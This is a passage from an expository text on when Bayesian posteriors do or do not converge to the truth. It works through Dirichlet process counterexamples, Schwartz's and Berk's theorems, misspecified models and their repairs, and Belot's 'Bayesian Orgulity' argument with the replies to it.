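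Suppose the base distribution is the Cauchy distribution, whose density is proportional to $1/(1+x^2)$. The true centre is 0, and each error is very close to either $-3$ or $3$, with equal probability. A pair of observations, one on each side, gives $\theta$ a likelihood proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\big(1+(\theta-3)^2\big)\big(1+(\theta+3)^2\big)}.$$

This is 1/100 at the true centre, $\theta = 0$, and reaches its maximum of 1/36 at $\theta = \pm\sqrt 8 \approx \pm 2.83$. After ten observations on each side, the likelihood at 2.83 is about 27,000 times the likelihood at 0. The posterior concentrates near 2.83 when most observations are on the right and near $-2.83$ when most are on the left. The majority changes sides infinitely often, so the posterior keeps moving between these two wrong values.

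Doob's theorem does not prevent this, because a Dirichlet process produces a discrete distribution with probability 1, so the set of continuous error distributions has prior probability zero. Choi and Ramamoorthi report that Diaconis and Freedman suggested studying natural priors and identifying where they are consistent, instead of searching for priors that are consistent everywhere.

### Counting clusters

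These exceptions arise in practice when researchers count populations using Dirichlet process mixtures, which give every finite mixture prior probability zero. For example, *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) discusses genetic data from 216 impalas of two subspecies. The program STRUCTURAMA uses a Dirichlet process mixture to infer the number of populations in such data.

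Since the model always has infinitely many components, the program reports the number of *clusters*, or groups of observations that come from the same component. This number does not converge to the true number of components.

*A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) proves this for data from a single standard normal distribution, so the correct number of components is 1. The model uses normal components with variance 1, whose means have an $N(0,1)$ prior. Its concentration parameter, which controls how readily new clusters form, is 1.

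The prior probability that all $n$ observations belong to one cluster is $1/n$. The prior probability that one observation has its own cluster and the rest share another is slightly higher, at $1/(n-1)$. Splitting off an observation lowers the likelihood by a factor of at most about $\sqrt 2$ when the sample mean is near zero, however large $n$ is. The posterior odds of two such clusters against one are therefore at least about 0.71, so in the limit the posterior probability of a single cluster is at most 0.59.

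Larger splits further reduce the posterior probability of the correct answer. When $n$ is large, the prior probability that a group of $k$ observations forms a separate cluster is about $1/k$ times that of a single cluster. For each fixed $k$, the average likelihood of these splits does not become negligible compared with that of a single cluster. Since the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots$ grows without bound, the posterior probability of the correct answer tends to zero in probability.

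The more general paper covers essentially all discrete families of components and many continuous ones, including multivariate normal distributions. With a fixed concentration parameter, the posterior probability of the true number of components almost surely does not converge to 1. In a simulation with four components, the posterior often added tiny extra clusters to the four large ones. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) reports a 2020 result that the number of clusters diverges for certain priors on the component parameters.

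The same posterior can still estimate the density of the data well, because tiny clusters hardly change the density. Miller and Harrison therefore blame misuse of the model rather than the model itself. A researcher who believes the number of populations is finite should use a prior that gives finite numbers positive probability, as in the sorted mixtures discussed earlier.

### Schwartz's theorem

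A statistician can also prove consistency at a particular truth that has prior probability zero. Lorraine Schwartz gave the main theorem of this kind in 1965. Suppose the observations are independent draws from a density $p_0$, let $U$ be a neighbourhood of $p_0$, and write

$$K(p_0, p) = \int p_0 \log\frac{p_0}{p}$$

for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The theorem has two conditions:

- For every $\varepsilon > 0$, the prior gives positive probability to the densities $p$ with $K(p_0, p) < \varepsilon$.
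- There are tests of $p_0$ against the densities outside $U$ whose probability of rejecting $p_0$ when it is true tends to zero, and whose probability of accepting it when it is false tends to zero uniformly over those densities.

The posterior probability of $U$ then tends to 1 almost surely when the data come from $p_0$. *Schwartz's Theorem and weak posterior consistency* gives a step-by-step proof. Let $R_n(p)$ be the likelihood ratio of $p$ to $p_0$ after $n$ observations. The posterior probability of everything outside $U$ is then

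$$\frac{\int_{p \notin U} R_n(p)\,\Pi(dp)}{\int R_n(p)\,\Pi(dp)}.$$

The first condition keeps the denominator from shrinking too fast. By the law of large numbers, the likelihood ratio for a density $p$ behaves roughly like $e^{-nK(p_0,p)}$. Since the prior gives positive probability to densities with arbitrarily small divergence, the denominator eventually exceeds $e^{-\beta n}$ for every $\beta > 0$.

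The second condition makes the numerator small. Almost surely, the test eventually accepts $p_0$, so we need only consider data where it does. When $p_0$ is true, the expected likelihood ratio over such data equals the probability that the test accepts $p_0$ when $p$ is true. So the expected numerator is at most the largest probability of wrongly accepting $p_0$.

We can make this probability exponentially small by taking a majority vote. We choose a block of $k$ observations long enough that both error probabilities are below 1/4, divide the data into $n/k$ such blocks, test each one, and follow the majority. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds each error probability by $e^{-n/(8k)}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $1/(8k)$, the numerator shrinks faster than the denominator, and the posterior probability outside $U$ falls exponentially.

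For a coin with a smooth, positive prior on its heads probability, both conditions hold at every value. The divergence between two coins changes continuously with the second coin's heads probability, so every Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood contains an interval, which has positive prior probability. The observed fraction of heads provides the test.

The prior of the observer of the counts fails the first condition. $P_0$ sometimes produces counts above $k$, which have probability zero under $P_k$, so the divergence from $P_0$ to every $P_k$ is infinite. The divergence to $Q$ is 0.174. The prior therefore gives probability zero to the set of distributions within a divergence of 0.1 from the truth, even though it gives positive probability to every total variation neighbourhood of the truth. Barron and colleagues find the same failure in Diaconis and Freedman's prior, which gives positive probability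 to every weak neighbourhood of the truth but none to the set of distributions with finite divergence from it.

The first condition is sufficient but not necessary. The observer's prior with weights $2^{-k}$ also violates it, yet her posterior is consistent. Kleijn gives a more familiar example, in which the data have a positive density on an interval of length 1 whose location is unknown. Any two different intervals each contain points outside the other, so the divergence is infinite. A prior with a smooth density for the location therefore cannot satisfy Schwartz's condition, but its posterior is consistent.

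The choice of neighbourhood also matters. A *weak neighbourhood* of $p_0$ contains the distributions that give nearly the same averages as $p_0$ for a finite set of bounded continuous functions. The sample averages of those functions provide the tests, so only the first condition needs checking. But a weak neighbourhood also contains densities that oscillate wildly around $p_0$. To prove consistency in Hellinger distance, Barron and colleagues add a condition that limits the prior probability of very rough densities. Choi and Ramamoorthi attribute another sufficient condition to Walker. It requires that, for every positive size, the model can be covered by countably many sets of that size whose prior probabilities have square roots with a finite sum.

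### What Doob's theorem lacks

Doob's proof uses martingales and Schwartz's uses tests, but Kleijn connects the two theorems by considering tests whose errors are small on average over the prior, rather than uniformly. For two sets of parameters with positive prior probability, such tests exist if and only if the posterior eventually distinguishes the sets at almost every parameter value. For independent observations under Doob's conditions, they exist for every measurable set and its complement, which gives another proof of Doob's theorem.

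So Doob's theorem already provides a form of Schwartz's second condition, but it gives no way to pass from an average over the prior to one particular truth. Kleijn considers a set $B$ of parameter values near the truth, and the distribution of the data when the parameter is drawn from the prior conditional on $B$. He requires that if an event's probability under this averaged distribution tends to zero faster than a given rate $a_n$, its probability under the truth also tends to zero. He calls this condition *remote contiguity*. When it holds and the average errors of the tests shrink faster than $a_n$, the posterior is consistent at the truth, in the sense of convergence in probability.

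Schwartz's first condition implies remote contiguity at exponential rates. If a density has a small divergence from the truth, its likelihood for the observed data is only slightly smaller, per observation, than the likelihood under the truth. Any event that is extremely improbable under the average over such densities must therefore be improbable under the truth.

This link breaks for the observer of the counts when her weights are $e^{-4^k}$. Let $B$ contain only the $P_k$ with $k$ large, and consider the event that the largest of $n$ counts is at least $\tfrac34\log_2 n$. Under the truth, its probability tends to 1. Under the average over $B$, it can happen only if $k$ is at least $\tfrac34\log_2 n$, which has probability roughly $e^{-n^{3/2}}$. She therefore treats an event that is almost certain to happen as nearly impossible, and no test can make up for this because the errors of tests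 against $Q$ shrink only exponentially in $n$. With weights $2^{-k}$, the event's averaged probability shrinks only like a power of $n$, which the tests can overcome.

### When two agents come to agree

If two agents with different priors both have consistent posteriors, their opinions about the parameter converge to the truth and therefore to each other. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a different result, about agreement in predictions. As Liang states it, suppose that two agents use the same model and their priors give probability zero to the same sets. Then, almost surely under either agent's joint distribution, the total variation distance between their predictions for the entire future tends to zero. This means that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event about future data also tends to zero.

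The agents need not agree about the parameter. In the earlier example, where the data revealed only the sum $a+b$, the statistician and her colleague permanently disagreed about whether $a$ is positive. Both priors have positive densities, so the theorem applies and their predictions merge. Their remaining disagreement has no consequences for future observations.

The condition on the priors matters because the theorem covers events about the infinite future. Suppose a coin is fair, and one agent assigns probability 1/2 to each of two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.5 and that it is 0.7, while another agent has a uniform prior over the chance of heads. Both eventually assign a probability of about 0.5 to heads on the next toss. But the first becomes nearly certain that the long-run fraction of heads will be exactly 0.5, while the second assigns zero probability to that event after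 any number of tosses.

Even when the condition holds, "almost surely" refers to the agents' own probabilities. Suppose two observers see the counts from the fair coin, one with prior weights proportional to $e^{-4^k}$ and the other with prior weights proportional to $2^{-k}$. Their priors give probability zero to the same sets, so each observer is certain in advance that their predictions will merge. But both priors give probability zero to the actual distribution of the counts. The first observer comes to give a count of 1 probability 0.7, the second comes to give it probability 0.5, and further data only make each more confident.

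## When no hypothesis in the model is true

The observer of the counts had hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth but gave them too little weight. A statistician can also be wrong because her model is *misspecified*, meaning it does not contain the distribution generating the data, and Doob's theorem then gives her no guarantee.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and a Bayesian considers only the values 0.5 and 0.8, with equal prior probabilities. Under her joint distribution, the long-run fraction of heads is almost surely 0.5 or 0.8, but the actual coin almost surely produces a fraction of 0.6. The records she will see therefore lie in a set to which her joint distribution gives probability zero, and the theorem guarantees nothing about her posterior on that set.

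The proof fails because the posterior is a martingale only under her joint distribution. With the actual coin, the first toss raises her probability that the coin is fair from 0.5 to about 0.516 on average.

### Certainty about a false hypothesis

This upward drift continues. The Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two hypotheses from the true coin are

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.020 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.8} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2} \approx 0.105.$$

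Their difference, about 0.085, is how much each toss raises the log-odds on 0.5 on average. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are about 4,700 to 1 in favour of 0.5. By the law of large numbers, her posterior probability that the coin is fair tends to 1, although the coin is not fair. This happens because Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other, and 0.5 fits the tosses better than 0.8 does.

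The posterior need not concentrate on the hypothesis numerically closest to the truth. If the true heads probability is 0.1 and the hypotheses are 0.001 and 0.3, the posterior concentrates on 0.3. The divergence is about 0.37 for 0.001 and about 0.12 for 0.3. The divergence for 0.001 is larger because that hypothesis assigns a probability of one in a thousand to an event that happens one time in ten.

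### A posterior that never settles

Now suppose the coin is fair and the hypotheses are 1/4 and 3/4. Each head multiplies the odds on 3/4 by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. If $S_n$ is the number of heads minus the number of tails, the log-odds are $S_n \ln 3$ and the posterior probability of 3/4 is

$$\frac{1}{1+3^{-S_n}}.$$

$S_n$ is a symmetric random walk, which almost surely visits every integer infinitely often. The posterior is 0.996 when $S_n = 5$ and 0.004 when $S_n = -5$. The posterior therefore comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often and never converges.

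Most of the time, the statistician is nearly certain of one hypothesis or the other. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, considered a fair coin and two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.4 or 0.6. They calculated that the posterior probability of each hypothesis lies between 0.01 and 0.99 in 27% of data sets with 1,000 tosses and in under 1% of those with a million.

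An exact tie is unusual, but a near-tie causes similar trouble for a long time. If the hypotheses are 0.42 and 0.6, the posterior eventually concentrates on 0.42, but after 1,000 tosses, 14.8% of data sets still give the worse hypothesis, 0.6, a posterior above 0.99. Yang and Zhu suspect this is a major reason Bayesian analyses of DNA produce near-certainty about evolutionary trees. Biologists who analyse the same sequences under different models of evolution sometimes get conflicting trees, each with a very high posterior.

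### Berk's theorem

Both coins are examples of a general result. In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to the *asymptotic carrier*, the set of hypotheses in the support of the prior that have the smallest divergence from the truth. Berk also gave an example in which the posterior never converges to any distribution over this set. In *Consistency a Posteriori*, Berk (1970) gave conditions for convergence to a single point and showed that exponential families meet them under mild assumptions.

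For a finite list of hypotheses and independent draws from one distribution, *The Bayesian Way* (2025) lists three conditions:

- Every hypothesis has a finite divergence from the truth.
- One hypothesis has a smaller divergence than all the others.
- Every hypothesis has positive prior probability.

The proof repeats the first coin's calculation for each hypothesis other than the closest one. The fair coin with hypotheses 1/4 and 3/4 violates the second condition. If the only hypotheses were "always heads" and "always tails", both divergences would be infinite. One head and one tail would rule out both hypotheses, and Bayes' formula would divide zero by zero.

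With a continuous parameter, the law of large numbers must hold for infinitely many hypotheses at once. It does if, for example, the parameter set is compact, the log-likelihood is continuous in the parameter, and a single function with a finite mean under the truth bounds the log-likelihood for all parameter values. The prior must also give positive probability to every neighbourhood of a closest value. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result to infinite-dimensional models, with conditions on the size of the model and the prior probability near the closest points.

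The posterior can still converge to the truth under a misspecified model if the model contains arbitrarily good approximations. *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Trees with Gaussian Process Splits* (2026) studies regression trees, which predict with step functions, when the true regression function is continuous. No tree is exactly right, but the prior gives positive probability to trees with arbitrarily small divergence from the true function, and the posterior concentrates around it.

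Berk's theorem describes a statistician who treats her model as exact. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) considers an economist who also has a prior over how wrong the model is. Her posterior concentrates on the closest parameter value if, under that prior, the error is negligible and large errors have very little probability. With heavier-tailed priors for the error, her posterior may not concentrate, so she stays uncertain about the parameter.

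### Dependent data

Berk assumed independent observations. Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) instead assumes that, for each hypothesis $\theta$, the log-likelihood ratio of the truth to $\theta$, divided by the number of observations, converges to a limit $h(\theta)$. It also assumes that the prior does not give too much weight to bad hypotheses whose likelihood takes a long time to fall. The posterior probability of a set of hypotheses then tends to zero unless the set contains hypotheses with $h(\theta)$ arbitrarily close to the infimum of $h$ over all hypotheses.

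Some of these conditions involve the data source as well as the prior, so a user who does not know the source cannot fully check them. Shalizi doubts that conditions on the prior alone can guarantee convergence under misspecification, at least with the same methods of proof.

Shalizi's example is a source that emits ones in blocks of even length, separated by zeros. Predicting the next symbol can require counting back to the start of the current block, which can be arbitrarily long, so no Markov chain with a finite memory describes the source exactly. Chains with longer memories can approximate it arbitrarily well. Under Shalizi's conditions, the posterior probability of each fixed memory length therefore tends to zero as data accumulate.

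The lamp from the section on Markov chains shows how a false model can lead to poor predictions. Suppose the lamp switches with probability 0.1 each minute, but a statistician assumes that the minutes are independent, with an unknown probability $p$ that the lamp is on. Her posterior concentrates on $p = 0.5$, which is the correct long-run frequency. But if the lamp is on now, it will be on in the next minute with probability 0.9, and she assigns this a probability of about 0.5.

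Her posterior is also too narrow. Successive minutes resemble each other, so the observed frequency varies three times as much between records as it would if the minutes were independent. In large samples, her 95% credible interval for the frequency contains the true value in only about 49% of records. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, describes this as a general problem. The posterior is still approximately normal around the closest parameter value, but its variance no longer matches the sampling variance of the estimate, and more data generally does not correct the mismatch.

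### When beliefs choose the data

If the statistician also chooses her actions, the closest hypothesis can depend on what she does. Economists study this with the *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, which Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016. In this equilibrium, the action is optimal given the belief, and the belief concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the data that the action produces. According to *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models* (2026), in many problems, if a myopic learner's action converges, the action it converges to must be part of such an equilibrium.

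For example, suppose a gambler's arm A pays with probability 0.7 and arm B with probability 0.5. She considers two hypotheses:

| | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

If she starts by favouring hypothesis 2, she plays B, whose payoffs fit hypothesis 2 better than hypothesis 1. With positive probability she plays B for ever and becomes certain that A pays only 0.3. The myopic gambler with a correct model could also abandon the better arm, but that gambler stayed uncertain about what it paid.

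Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) point out in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that actions need not converge. Suppose both arms pay with probability 0.5, but the gambler believes that one pays with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6, and does not know which is which. Whichever arm she plays pays about half the time, which is closer to 0.6 than to 0.9, so she comes to think that the other arm is the better one, and she switches arms infinitely often.

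*Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) examines when a wrong model survives. It compares the actual payoffs of people who hold different models and interact strategically, since a model that costs its users money might be expected to die out.

### A regression with too many easy points

A wrong model can do more harm than Berk's theorem might suggest, even if its closest hypothesis is useful. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, ran experiments in which the closest hypothesis was exactly what a user would want, but standard Bayesian inference was very slow to find it.

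They simulated a regression with up to 50 covariates, of which only the first four mattered, each with coefficient 0.1. For each observation, they flipped a fair coin. On heads, they set all the covariates and the response to exactly zero. On tails, they drew the covariates from independent standard normal distributions and gave the response normal noise with variance 1/20. The model's only error was to assume the same noise variance for every observation. The closest hypothesis had the correct coefficients and the correct average noise variance, 1/40.

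Over the first 100 observations, the standard posterior's squared prediction error was on average about three times that of the closest hypothesis. The posterior favoured models with far too many covariates and overstated its own accuracy. It eventually recovered, but took much longer when Grünwald and van Ommen allowed 100 covariates instead of 50. When they removed the easy points and made the noise constant, standard inference worked very well with either number of covariates.

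The fair coin helps explain this. The hypotheses 1/4 and 3/4 are both bad, but their equal mixture gives heads its true probability of 1/2. In the regression, the posterior likewise mixes complicated hypotheses that are individually bad but whose average assigns high probability to the data. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*. It keeps the posterior on bad hypotheses, even though their mixture scores well by the logarithm of the probability it gives each new observation.

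Grünwald and van Ommen call their own set-up "evilly chosen", and the effect shrinks if the easy points vary slightly. In the published version (2017), they also stress that finite experiments cannot prove inconsistency, though their results suggest that with infinitely many covariates the posterior would never recover. Peter Grünwald and John Langford had already proved such a failure for a more artificial classification problem.

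### Signs of a wrong model

A high posterior probability is not evidence that a model is adequate, so a user has to compare the model's predictions with data. In a *predictive check*, she simulates data from the fitted model and checks whether the real data look similar. If a statistician is certain that a coin is fair but it lands heads with probability 0.6, she expects about 500 heads in the next 1,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 16, but will see about 600.

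A check can reveal that a model is wrong only if it measures a feature the model predicts badly. If the statistician counts the minutes the lamp is on, her model passes because she fitted it to that frequency. If she counts how often the lamp switches in 1,000 minutes, she sees about 100 switches, but her model predicts about 500.

A posterior that keeps swinging between hypotheses is another warning that the model may be wrong. By Ville's inequality, a statistician whose posterior probability for a hypothesis has reached 0.99 should give probability at most 1/99 to its ever falling to 0.01. The same bound applies to the return, so she should give probability at most 1/9,801 to a fall and a full recovery. If the coin is fair and the model allows only 1/4 and 3/4 as the probability of heads, such swings almost surely recur forever. The median wait for each swing is about 220 tosses and the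 expected wait is infinite, so a steady posterior does not show that the model is right.

The posterior may also move towards more and more complicated hypotheses as the sample grows. Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026), in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, fitted mixtures of normal distributions to the velocities of galaxies. As they increased the sample from 40 galaxies to 4,000, the posterior moved to more and more components. If the true groups are not exactly normal, the posterior from a large sample favours using several normal components for one group.

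### Widening the model

The most direct repair is to add the missing hypotheses. A uniform prior on the heads probability makes the posterior consistent for both coins in this section. For the lamp, the statistician needs a model with memory, because no prior on $p$ alone is enough.

Adding hypotheses after seeing the data can give a false one a high posterior probability. Suppose that after 20 tosses of a fair coin someone proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly this sequence, followed by a head. This hypothesis gives the past data probability 1, while the fair coin gives them $2^{-20}$. Even with prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against the new hypothesis, the posterior odds are about 1,000 to 1 in its favor. If the next toss is a tail, someone can propose another hypothesis that fits all 21 tosses.

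*Bayesian learning* (De Heide, 2021) shows that because of such endless overfitting, several proposed methods for adding hypotheses lose the guarantee of convergence, even when the true hypothesis is eventually on the list. The agent can restore the guarantee by giving a new hypothesis no credit for old data. She sets the hypothesis's likelihood for those data equal to the probability she gave them, and limits the prior probability available for later additions. A new hypothesis can then gain probability only by predicting future data well.

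### Tempering and other repairs

When no better model is available, the statistician can *temper* the likelihood by raising it to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' formula, which makes the data count for less. For the lamp, $\eta = 1/9$ triples the width of the posterior and restores correct coverage in large samples. Jewson notes that when a model has several parameters, one exponent generally cannot correct the uncertainty about all of them.

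Grünwald and van Ommen choose the exponent with an algorithm called SafeBayes. For each candidate value of $\eta$, it goes through the data in order and computes the expected log-loss, on the next observation, of a single hypothesis drawn from the tempered posterior. It picks the exponent with the smallest total loss. Ordinary Bayesian scoring uses the averaged prediction instead, so it favors the mixtures that caused the problem. Choosing $\eta$ that way failed in the experiments.

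SafeBayes quickly found the four relevant covariates. It needed about twice as many observations as in the experiment with a correct model, as expected when half the data are uninformative. With a correct model, it did slightly worse than standard inference when averaging over models of different sizes. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their supplementary material that SafeBayes cannot solve some problems of misspecification.

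The two coins are among them. Tempering with a fixed exponent only multiplies the log-odds by $\eta$, so the first posterior still concentrates on 0.5 and the second still swings between 0 and 1. *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (2020) suggests averaging the posteriors from many data sets, each drawn with replacement from the original data. Suppose a fair coin gives 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses. The ordinary posterior odds on 3/4 against 1/4 are $3^{100}$ to 1, but about 16% of the resampled data sets have more tails than heads, so the averaged posterior for 3/4 is about 0.84.

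Choi and colleagues instead estimate how much worse each model predicts than the best one, with a margin of uncertainty, and select the simplest model within a chosen tolerance. For good predictions, *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) proposes moving only part of the way from the old belief to the Bayesian posterior after each observation, by a fraction such as $1/n$. With finitely many hypotheses and outcomes, and independent observations, the predictions then converge to those of the closest mixture of hypotheses. For the 0.6 coin, the weights on the hypotheses 0.5 and 0.8 tend to 2/3 and 1/3, so the predicted probability of heads tends to the correct value of 0.6, although both hypotheses are false.

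## Whether certainty of reaching the truth is a fault

The statistician whose two hypotheses left out the true coin was certain that her posterior would converge to the truth, and she was wrong. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) objects to such certainty even when the agent's model leaves nothing out. Belot argues that, on some questions, a Bayesian agent fails to reach the truth on most possible sequences of data, in a topological sense of "most", yet must assign probability zero to failing.

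### A machine that may break down

A machine prints an endless sequence of zeros and ones, and an agent wants to know whether it will print only zeros from some point on. Call this hypothesis $Z$. The infinite record determines whether $Z$ is true, so by Lévy's law her posterior for $Z$ converges to the truth with probability one under her prior. But no finite record determines whether $Z$ is true, since any finite string could be followed by only zeros or by infinitely many ones.

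Suppose she gives probability 1/2 to the machine being sound, in which case it prints the results of fair coin tosses forever. A faulty machine prints the results of $t$ fair tosses and then only zeros. Given that the machine is faulty, she gives $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A sound machine almost surely prints infinitely many ones, so her prior probability for $Z$ is 1/2.

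If the last 1 so far was at position $m$ and $k$ zeros have followed it, summing over the possible breakdown times gives posterior odds on $Z$ of

$$\frac{2^{k+1} + 2^{-k}}{3 \times 2^m}.$$

Each further zero roughly doubles these odds, and a new 1 at position $m$ resets them to $2^{-m}$. After 0001, her posterior for $Z$ is 0.06. Eight more zeros raise it to 0.91, a 1 at position 13 lowers it to about 0.0001, and seventeen more zeros bring it back to 0.91.

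This can go on forever if the machine prints ones at positions 4, 13, 31, 67, 139 and so on, each roughly doubling the length of the record. Her posterior then returns to 0.91 before every new 1. The sequence contains infinitely many ones, so $Z$ is false, but her posterior never converges.

She gives probability zero to being misled in this way. With a sound machine, the chance that $m+4$ zeros follow a 1 at position $m$ is $2^{-(m+4)}$. These chances have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma such runs almost surely occur only finitely often.

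### How large the failure set is

An agent's *failure set* for a hypothesis contains the data sequences on which her posterior does not converge to the hypothesis's truth value. The other sequences form her *success set*. An agent keeps an open mind about $Z$ if no finite string makes her certain of $Z$ or of its negation. Belot shows that every such agent has a topologically large failure set for $Z$.

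Suppose such an agent has seen some finite string. She still gives $Z$ positive probability, and by Lévy's law her posterior tends to 1 on almost all the infinite continuations that make $Z$ true. So some finite continuation drives her posterior above 0.9. The same argument applied to the negation of $Z$ shows that another drives it below 0.1. Alternating the two kinds of continuation produces a sequence on which her posterior never converges.

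Let $S_j$ be the set of sequences on which her posterior rises from below 0.1 to above 0.9 at least $j$ times. A finite string is enough to show that a sequence belongs to $S_j$, and every finite string can be extended to one that does. The sequences outside $S_j$ therefore form a nowhere dense set. The sequences outside at least one $S_j$ form a countable union of these sets, which is meagre. All other sequences are in the failure set, so the success set is meagre. The complement of a meagre set is *comeagre*, and topologists regard its members as typical.

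Meagre sets can be described by a game in which two players take turns adding a finite string of any length to a growing sequence. A set is meagre exactly when the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of it. In the example of the agent with the machine, the second player does this by adding a 1 on each turn and then enough zeros to bring the agent's posterior back above 0.9, whatever the first player has done.

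An agent who closes her mind still has a failure set. If she is certain that the machine is sound, she gives $Z$ probability zero forever, so she fails on every sequence that makes $Z$ true. More generally, if a finite string permanently fixes an agent's opinion, some continuations of that string make the opinion false. Every prior therefore fails on infinitely many sequences, and every finite string is the start of at least one of them.

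Belot notes that these results are not peculiar to Bayesians, since they hold for any method that guesses after each digit whether $Z$ is true. Belot objects that a Bayesian has to be certain of avoiding the failures. An agent might think a prior well suited to the problem and still suspect that she will fail to reach the truth, but she cannot express that suspicion in any prior. Belot considers this a defect in Bayesianism as a theory of rationality, because it means "forbidding a reasonable epistemological modesty".

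### Two defences that Belot anticipates

A Bayesian might dismiss the failure set as sceptical fantasies, like the possibility that all our senses deceive us. Belot replies that here the data eventually refute every false hypothesis about which sequence the machine is printing. If every finite string has positive prior probability, the agent's posterior concentrates around the true sequence. She becomes certain of any given digit once she has seen it, but her opinion about $Z$ can still swing back and forth.

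Alternatively, rationality might require agents to have priors that let finite data settle the question. Belot's counterexample is a researcher who records every second which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is closer to the planet's centre. She thinks the motion is probably chaotic but may be periodic. Chaotic motion can look periodic for long stretches, and the period might be very long, so she has good reason never to treat the question as settled.

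Forbidding open-minded priors would still leave a problem with calibration. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of snow each day, and it snows exactly when that probability is below 1/2. On days when her forecast is at least 1/2, it is too high by at least 1/2 on average, and on the other days it is too low by more than 1/2. Every Bayesian forecaster gives probability zero to being this badly calibrated in the long run, but Belot shows that each is badly calibrated on a comeagre set of sequences.

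### Why a coherent agent cannot keep the doubt

The agent must give endless swings probability zero because Ville's inequality limits how probable swings in her posterior can be. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 followed by a fall back to 0.1 has probability at most 1/81, so three such round trips in succession have probability at most 1/531,441.

If she gave endless swings a probability of 1%, she would have to give three round trips at least 1% too, which contradicts the bound. Her posteriors already reflect her doubts about being misled. A posterior of 0.1 that was likely to return to 0.9 should have been higher.

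If she gives a particular trap sequence positive prior probability, it will no longer mislead her, but other sequences now will. Suppose she gives prior probability 0.01 to the sequence with ones at positions 4, 13, 31, 67 and so on, and scales down her other probabilities accordingly. If the machine prints that sequence, her posterior for $Z$ at position 30 is below one in a million instead of 0.91.

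Belot makes the same point about adjusting a prior, and adds that a tiny adjustment can make the failure set much larger. The agent who is certain that the machine is sound fails only on the countably many sequences that make $Z$ true. If she gives the faulty machine a probability of one in a million, she succeeds on all of those sequences, but her failure set becomes comeagre. By the topological standard, then, refusing to consider a breakdown is better than considering it. This counts against using the topological size of the failure set to judge how well someone inquires.

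### Inquiry that is long but finite

In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, Simon Huttegger gives several replies to Belot. One is that Bayesians do not expect to learn the truth about everything. The statistician who wondered which workshop made her coin knew in advance that she might never find out from the tosses. This is correct, and Belot accepts it, giving the similar example of tossing a coin to find out whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. But in the disputed case the infinite record does settle $Z$, so the reply does not apply.

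Huttegger also doubts that an open mind is always desirable. No prior can be open-minded about every hypothesis, because at most countably many sequences can have positive probability. Closing one's mind early also seems sensible in some cases. Suppose an agent is certain that a coin's heads probability is rational, and she gives positive prior probability to each rational value from 0 to 1. At first she gives some probability to all the tosses being the same, but after one head and one tail she is certain that they will never settle into all heads or all tails. Still, Belot needs only some cases in which an open mind is reasonable, and the machine that may break down looks like one.

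Huttegger's main reply is that nobody observes an infinite sequence. Infinite sequences are a convenient stand-in for long finite ones when the number of observations has no fixed limit. If every finite string has positive prior probability, every string begins some sequence in the success set, just as it begins one in the failure set. So no finite record can show an agent that her sequence is in the failure set.

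On this reading, the theorem leaves the agent quite modest. After 0001 and eight zeros, her posterior for $Z$ is 0.91, so she gives probability 0.09 to $Z$ being false. She can also bound the probability of later mistakes. If the machine is sound, the chance that her posterior for $Z$ exceeds 1/2 at the twentieth digit or any later one is at most 1/1,024. She expects to make mistakes, though they become less likely as the record grows, and she is certain only that they will eventually stop.

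Huttegger makes the idea precise with a construction that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1948. It treats two events as the same if the agent gives probability zero to their differing. The failure set then counts as the impossible event, so convergence to the truth has no exceptions. Huttegger justifies this by arguing that finite observations cannot distinguish events that differ so little.

This justification is incomplete. Finite observations cannot distinguish $Z$ from its negation either, but the construction treats them as distinct because the agent gives each probability 1/2. The differences it ignores therefore depend on her prior as well as on what she can observe. The construction cannot settle whether her prior neglects too much, because it starts by discarding whatever the prior neglects.

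### Must an agent doubt herself, or may she?

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue that the topological standard behind Belot's criticism defeats itself. They take the standard to consist of two rules:

- Never give probability 1 to a meagre set.
- Give probability 0 to every hypothesis that is a meagre set.

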